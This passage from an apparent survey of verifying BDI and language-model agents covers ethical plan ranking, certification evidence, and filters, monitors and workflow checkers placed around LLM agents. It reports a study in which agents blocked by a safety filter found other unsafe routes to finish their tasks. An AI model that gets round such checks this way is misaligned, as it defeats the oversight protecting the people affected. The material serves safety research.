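The agent uses its ordinary plans, which Dennis and colleagues assume are ethical, as long as they work. If no plan applies, or those available have failed, the agent requests new ones from a planner, which labels each with the principles it might violate. The agent then chooses the plan whose most serious possible violation is least serious. If plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations of that seriousness, and then compares less serious violations in the same way.

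In one example, the brakes fail while the aircraft is lining up for take-off. Higher numbers mean more serious violations.

| Plan | Principles at risk | Most serious |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left off the runway | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right off the runway | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

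The agent turns left. The rule does not factor in how likely or severe a violation is, so a plan with a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person would rank below a plan certain to destroy the aircraft and all the runway lights.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports proofs that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and that it chooses the least unethical plan if every plan violates some principle. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) stresses that this ethical reasoning is meant for exceptional circumstances, in which the system may have to rely on planning or learning methods that are hard to verify.

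An obvious objection is that the proof doesn't check the ranking itself. The original paper's program listing for the brake failure reverses the ranks, with 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 for a collision with a manned aircraft. This is probably only a mistake in the listing, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But an agent that combined these ranks with the rule above would drive straight at the manned aircraft and still satisfy the verified property, because it would be following its ranking correctly.

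Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, accept that a program can follow a ranking correctly even if the ranking is wrong. They therefore distinguish properties that test whether a program implements its ethical theory correctly from those that test whether the theory gives the right answer in specific situations. For an emergency landing, they checked every combination of four options: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The aircraft landed on the road only if the empty field was unavailable. Such a check would also have exposed the reversed ranks.

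They also argue that it is not enough for the people affected to approve the rules in advance. Their example is a smart home that must evacuate its occupants in a fire. It follows the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. The programmers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. At night, people can find their way out only if the lights are on. Turning on the lights therefore counted as a bad means to a good end, and the house did not evacuate anyone. The programmers had not foreseen this and could not at first agree on how to fix it.

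Checking specific situations answers the objection well when people agree on what should happen, but it covers only the situations someone has thought of and cannot settle real dilemmas. *Formal Raising* (2026) still describes the original result as establishing the most ethical choice "according to a specified policy".

### What regulators need as evidence

Fisher, Collins and colleagues write in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification often involves verifying a system against essential requirements set by a regulator. These requirements differ between industries.

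Under DO-178C, the main software standard in aviation, developers should trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests. A supplement, DO-333, explains how formal methods can provide some of the evidence. If a tool replaces part of the checking, developers must also qualify it by showing that it is reliable enough for that use. UK guidance from 2010, cited by Webster and colleagues, required unmanned aircraft to be as safe as manned ones, behave equivalently and be transparent to other airspace users.

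IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, limits how often they may fail. A safety function that is rarely needed must fail less than once in ten demands at the lowest safety level, and less than once in ten thousand at the highest. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a function meets the stricter limit, engineers would need about 30,000 independent, realistic trials without a failure. Nuclear power plants have their own standard, IEC 61513, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for both a high-quality development process and independent checks of the finished system.

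Verifying the agent provides only part of this evidence.

| Evidence | What agent verification provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The software meets its requirements | An exhaustive check of the agent's choices, within an environment model | Assurance that the formulas and the environment model are right |
| The system responds in time | Nothing from Agent Java PathFinder; Uppaal can check a separate model | A reliable link between that model and the program |
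| The failure rate is low enough | Nothing | Data on sensors, computers and motors |
| The tools are trustworthy | Published rules for the language, and regression tests | Qualification of the model checker |
| The safety function is independent | A small agent that can run separately | Separate sensors and computers |

Regulators have shown interest in the approach. Staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation helped write principles under which autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends BDI agents for a system's main decisions because engineers can then verify those decisions. Neither the principles nor the paper approves a particular agent.

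### Why so few agents are in service

None of the agents described here was in routine operation. The aircraft agent flew only in a simulator, the platoon ran in a simulator and on small rovers, and the nuclear robot worked in a simulated store and a laboratory. The satellites discussed earlier also ran only in simulation and in a test facility.

According to Webster and colleagues, manufacturers want settled regulations before they invest in autonomous aircraft, while regulators hesitate to write them without experience of such aircraft. Under international guidance from 2011, a remote pilot was also considered essential, although an aircraft that loses its radio link has to make its own decisions for a while.

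Benjumea and colleagues expect that nuclear site operators or regulators would have to accept both Agent Java PathFinder and Dafny before anyone could use the robot in practice. Their operating system would also need attention because it has no safety certification. They note that Gwendolen has few users. Its developers helped them, but most companies would not have that help.

An agent that only stops a robot would be the easiest to certify because it is small enough to check completely, but a company has the least reason to buy it because a hardware cut-off can do the same job. An agent becomes worthwhile when it has to choose between several responses, such as stopping, going round an obstacle or returning to the door. The check then has to cover more plans and percepts, and Kamali and colleagues had to leave out the procedures for lost messages when they reached this point.

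## Learned components and language models in the agent

The agents in the aircraft, platoon and nuclear examples could respond only to situations their programmers had foreseen. A learned component can handle a wider range of situations because it generalises from examples instead of following written rules. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, have the widest range and can turn a message into beliefs, write a plan or make every decision. But a neural network stores what it has learned as millions or billions of numbers, which a model checker cannot search the way it searches a plan library. How much of the agent can still be checked therefore depends on which part is learned.

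*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reviews 98 works and sorts them by the part of the agent that uses learning. Some works appear under more than one part.

| Part of the agent | Works | Typical use of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 8 | Recognising objects in images |
| Belief revision | 7 | Turning sensor data or a person's request into beliefs |
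| Belief representation | 46 | Keeping beliefs as text or inside a neural network |
| Generating possible goals | 0 | |
| Filtering intentions | 3 | Selecting which goals to commit to |
| Planning | 62 | Writing, choosing or repairing plans |

The table leaves out the representation of desires, for which the survey counts six works but lists fifteen. The survey includes any agent that fits the BDI model at least partly, even if its designers never mention beliefs or intentions. Half of the works use language models.

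Agiollo and Omicini suspect that the neglected parts are those whose output needs checking, such as keeping beliefs consistent. They also found that only 25 of the 98 designs keep learning while the agent runs, and only 38 have published code.

### Learned perception

In a robot that Wei and Hindriks described in 2012, a learned classifier identified objects and a GOAL program decided what to do about them. Using a learned classifier hardly affects the verification of the agent, because a model checker supplies percepts at random whether "obstacle" comes from a distance threshold or a neural network. If a check that allowed every combination of percepts showed that the robot never chooses to drive to a waypoint it believes is hot, that result holds however bad the classifier is.

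When an agent's beliefs come from a neural network, it is harder to justify assuming that they match the facts, because the network can assign high confidence to wrong outputs. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) proposes a perception module that checks each new report against the agent's knowledge of physical constraints. It could reject a report that the robot has jumped from waypoint 1 to waypoint 4 in a tenth of a second, but it would accept a plausible mistake, such as a missed obstacle.

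Sifakis writes that safety-critical systems require a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee that rate. Testing could not establish it, because under the 3/*n* rule engineers would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of operation, to show it with 95% confidence.

### Learned choice between plans

Programmers can also write the plans themselves and let the agent learn which one to use. Agiollo and Omicini describe several agents that use decision trees, which are learned sequences of yes-or-no questions, to estimate whether a plan will succeed in the current situation. Some of these agents update their trees after each attempt.

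Safety properties can still hold after this change. If a check lets the agent choose any applicable plan, as CAN-verify does, then a property it proves, such as "never enters a hot waypoint", holds whatever the agent learns. A check that assumes Gwendolen's default plan order does not guarantee this.

Liveness properties are easier to violate. Suppose a robot can approach waypoint 4 from the north or the south and has learned to prefer the north. If rubble then permanently blocks that side and the robot keeps choosing the northern plan, it never takes its measurement. A check over all possible choices would find this run. The programmer could then add a rule that excludes a plan after two failures, and check the program again.

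In Montagna and colleagues' Jason agent, a decision tree recommends an action. The recommendation enters the belief base, and ordinary plans determine whether to follow it or to use rules written by experts. A model checker can treat the recommendation like any other percept.

### Plans written by a language model

Of the 62 planning works in the survey, 51 generate plans from scratch, many of them with language models. Only a few produce plans in a rigorous symbolic form. A plan written as ordinary text, such as "check the far corner, then come back", has no precise meaning that a verifier can check. The plans that Léveillé derives from logic are already symbolic.

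If a language model writes its plan using actions from the capability base, a small program can check every precondition before the agent adopts the plan. The program would reject a plan that drives away from waypoint 4 and then measures the radiation there. It can also test whether any step takes the robot to a hot waypoint. The check is quick because it follows a single run, but its result holds only if the actions work as described and no other intention interferes.

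Someone also has to provide the action descriptions and the goal in a formal language, and language models often make mistakes when they translate them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a single benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the usual input language for planners, had the right meaning. A checker that works from a wrong translation can approve a plan for the wrong goal. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain.

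### A language model inside an agent program

Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea (2026), in *astra-langchain4j*, describe a library that lets programs in ASTRA call a language model. It has a mechanism for each direction:

- **From beliefs to prompt.** The programmer links a pattern of belief to a sentence. For instance, the pattern `on(A, B)` goes with "block A is on top of B". When the program calls the model, the library looks up every matching belief and adds a sentence for each to the prompt, the text sent to the model.
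- **From reply to program.** The programmer asks for the answer in a fixed format, such as "Play X at 1, 2". The library matches the reply against the same format and extracts the values, which the program can then use in an action.

In one of their examples, an orchestrating agent plans a three-day trip to Nepal by asking four assistants in turn for an itinerary, local activities, language tips and a summary. Each assistant passes its request to a language model. Suppose the first reply includes a bus that does not exist.

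| Step | What happens | Where the false statement is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator sends the request to the first assistant | Nowhere yet |
| 2 | The assistant builds a prompt from its role description and the request | Nowhere yet |
| 3 | The model returns an itinerary that includes the bus | In a variable of the assistant's plan |
| 4 | The assistant sends the text to the orchestrator | In a message |
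| 5 | The orchestrator executes `+responded(sender, result)` | **In the belief base** |
| 6 | The orchestrator sends the request and the reply to the next assistant | In the next prompt |

No step checks the text, though the new belief is strictly true because it records only that the assistant gave this reply. The danger would increase if a plan extracted a fact such as `bus(kathmandu, 6)` from the reply and guards relied on it. Source labels like Jason's would help, since a guard could require confirmation from a timetable before the agent buys a ticket.

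The printed code also never deletes the old reply, so on a second trip the orchestrator might find it and continue without waiting for a new one. In step 6, the code appends the original request instead of the reply. This is probably a mistake, since the accompanying text describes the step the same way the table does.

In another example, an agent builds towers of blocks. The model returns a list of actions, and after each "pick up" the agent waits until it believes it is holding the block. That belief comes from the simulated world, so the model cannot make the agent believe an action has worked. However, the printed code sets no time limit on the wait, so the agent could wait forever after a failed grasp.

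In the third example, the agent plays noughts and crosses. The model sometimes chose a square already taken, and the printed program does not check for this. The agent's beliefs include the state of the board, so a single guard could have rejected the move.

The model usually lost to a simple program that takes the first free square. Asking it to evaluate its own moves did not help, and sometimes it rejected every available move. Another version first prompted the model to judge whether the position could be lost. This version beat the simple program consistently at one point, but the same code was losing again when rerun on a later day. In the tower example, the model could plan the tower a-b-c but not b-a-d.

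Collier and colleagues conclude that language models are easy to connect to an agent language but poor at decisions that depend on context, and that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect the results. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024, so their results from games are weak evidence of what current models can do. The ease of integration and the need to check replies do not depend on which model is used.

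Asking a language model to look for contradictions is not a reliable check. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) reports a small trial in which researchers gave a language model a formal vocabulary for beliefs, desires and intentions. The vocabulary helped the model make contradictions explicit in some cases but not all.

### BDI structure around a language model

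The reverse design starts with the language model and puts a BDI structure around it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) says it is relatively clear that language models have no beliefs or desires in the human sense, but recommends the BDI framework for organising what agents built on them do.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, works this out in some detail. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory, desires to its goals and limits, and intentions to the plans and tool calls in progress. The language model may propose any of these, but ordinary software decides what to adopt. It does so at three points:

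- Adoption filters decide whether a proposed goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or a person's approval.
- Execution monitors stop a plan when a precondition fails or the situation no longer supports it.
- Reconsideration policies set which signals make the agent plan again, and how often it may do so.

In Nowaczyk's imagined example, a system manages the batteries of a fleet of autonomous vehicles. When one vehicle overheats, the language model suggests that recent fast charging caused it, and proposes a simulation followed, if necessary, by a reduction in power. The surrounding software checks that the explanation fits known faults and that the model has filled in every command correctly. It then runs the simulation, and reduces the vehicle's power, a reversible step, only if the predicted risk exceeds a set limit. If any check fails, the software does nothing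 to the vehicle and calls a person.

If the surrounding software is a BDI program, the methods described earlier can verify it. The model checker treats the language model as part of the environment and considers every command it could propose in the required format. A property such as □(A reduce_power → B risk_confirmed) proved this way holds for any language model. Proving an "eventually" property still requires assuming that the model will at some point propose something useful.

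Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that handle transactions, in which a filter of this kind blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it shows why a filter that judges single actions may not make a whole task safe.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* warns that language models may respond too slowly for agents that work in real time, so an emergency stop should not wait for a model's response.

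### Do the stated beliefs and plans drive the actions?

In a BDI program, guards query the belief base, so anyone with the program can work out how deleting `hot(w4)` would change the agent's choices. A language model can write "waypoint 4 is hot, so I will avoid it". That sentence becomes part of the model's input and may influence its next step, but the step also depends on the rest of the input and on the network's weights.

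*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluates agents by their actions and ignores their stated reasons, citing earlier evidence that a model's stated reasons need not reflect the computation behind its answer. The agents received ordinary-language descriptions of 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks or assigning patients to beds. Ten of the tasks were impossible. A PDDL model of each task, hidden from the agent, determined whether each action was possible and whether the agent had reached the goal.

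Each language model worked offline, where it had to write a complete plan in advance, and online, where it acted step by step and could inspect the current state at any time. An impossible action ended an online attempt. Acting online should be no harder than planning offline, because an agent can request the full task description, write the same plan and then carry it out.

The best offline combination solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, while the best online combination solved only 40%. Online agents inspected the state before 7.3% of their actions, and about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare the online agents to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, did not help. The critic received the same history as the agent and could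 not inspect the state.

The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. Cohen and Levesque's rule for dropping goals believed impossible would therefore seldom have applied.

These results apply to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. The researchers chose models without training in long reasoning, and newer models may do much better. The tests don't settle whether the models' stated plans caused their actions. They show that a persuasive plan is poor evidence of competence, and that actions can be checked wherever the task has a formal description. The researchers recommend a validator that blocks impossible actions before the agent takes them.

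### Checking the workflow and not the words

Many language-model agents follow a workflow graph. Each node is a step (a model call, a tool call, a branching point or a person's approval), and the arrows show which step may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads such graphs from four common programming frameworks and checks them before the agent runs.

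In Agentproof's main example, an agent sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. The developer has forgotten to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step, so those replies are never sent. Agentproof reports the dead end and the path that leads to it. It also checks for exits the agent cannot reach, loops it cannot leave, badly formed branching points, undeclared tools and a missing human approval step. Checking a graph of 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

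Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows. It found structural faults in five and no human approval step in ten, although some of those ten may not need one. The researchers wrote the workflows and included faults on purpose, so the results do not measure how common such faults are in practice.

The tool can also check temporal rules, which are as easy to get wrong here as in the Rules of the Air. One is meant to ensure approval for new software:

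```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

Xavier and colleagues define this form to require approval after one deployment and before the next, so a workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval passes. Another check in the same tool is closer to the intention because it requires every path to a sensitive tool to go through a human step. But for one framework, the tool identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss a step called "manager approval".

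Even a perfect graph guarantees nothing about the text the model produces at each node. The repaired email agent always reaches the sending step, but it may classify an urgent message as normal or promise a refund the company does not offer. Xavier and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors from the scope of their work.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) gives each node a precondition and a postcondition, and checks that every precondition holds when the agent reaches the node. It must assume that a language-model step can make its postcondition true if its precondition is true at the start. The rescue robot's proof similarly assumes perfect sensors. If each step meets its postcondition 95% of the time, independently of the others, a workflow with eight such steps meets all eight postconditions in only 66% of runs.

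### Range or exhaustive checks

Language-model agents now do far more than agents limited to hand-written plan libraries. Companies use them in software engineering, health care and customer service. Nobody could have written in advance all the plans needed for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A plan library allows a check that covers every choice the agent can make, but Dantas and colleagues found nothing comparable for language-model agents. None of the approaches they reviewed was sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the intended meaning of the requirements and keeping the agent useful.

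This matters less when someone can check the result before it takes effect. A proof assistant rejects a faulty proof before it does any harm, but a robot in a nuclear store cannot undo a collision, so its actions need checking beforehand.

The two kinds of agent can run on the same robot. For example, a language model could take over the Scout Mini's navigation without any change to the safety agent's plan, and the results of verifying that plan would still apply.
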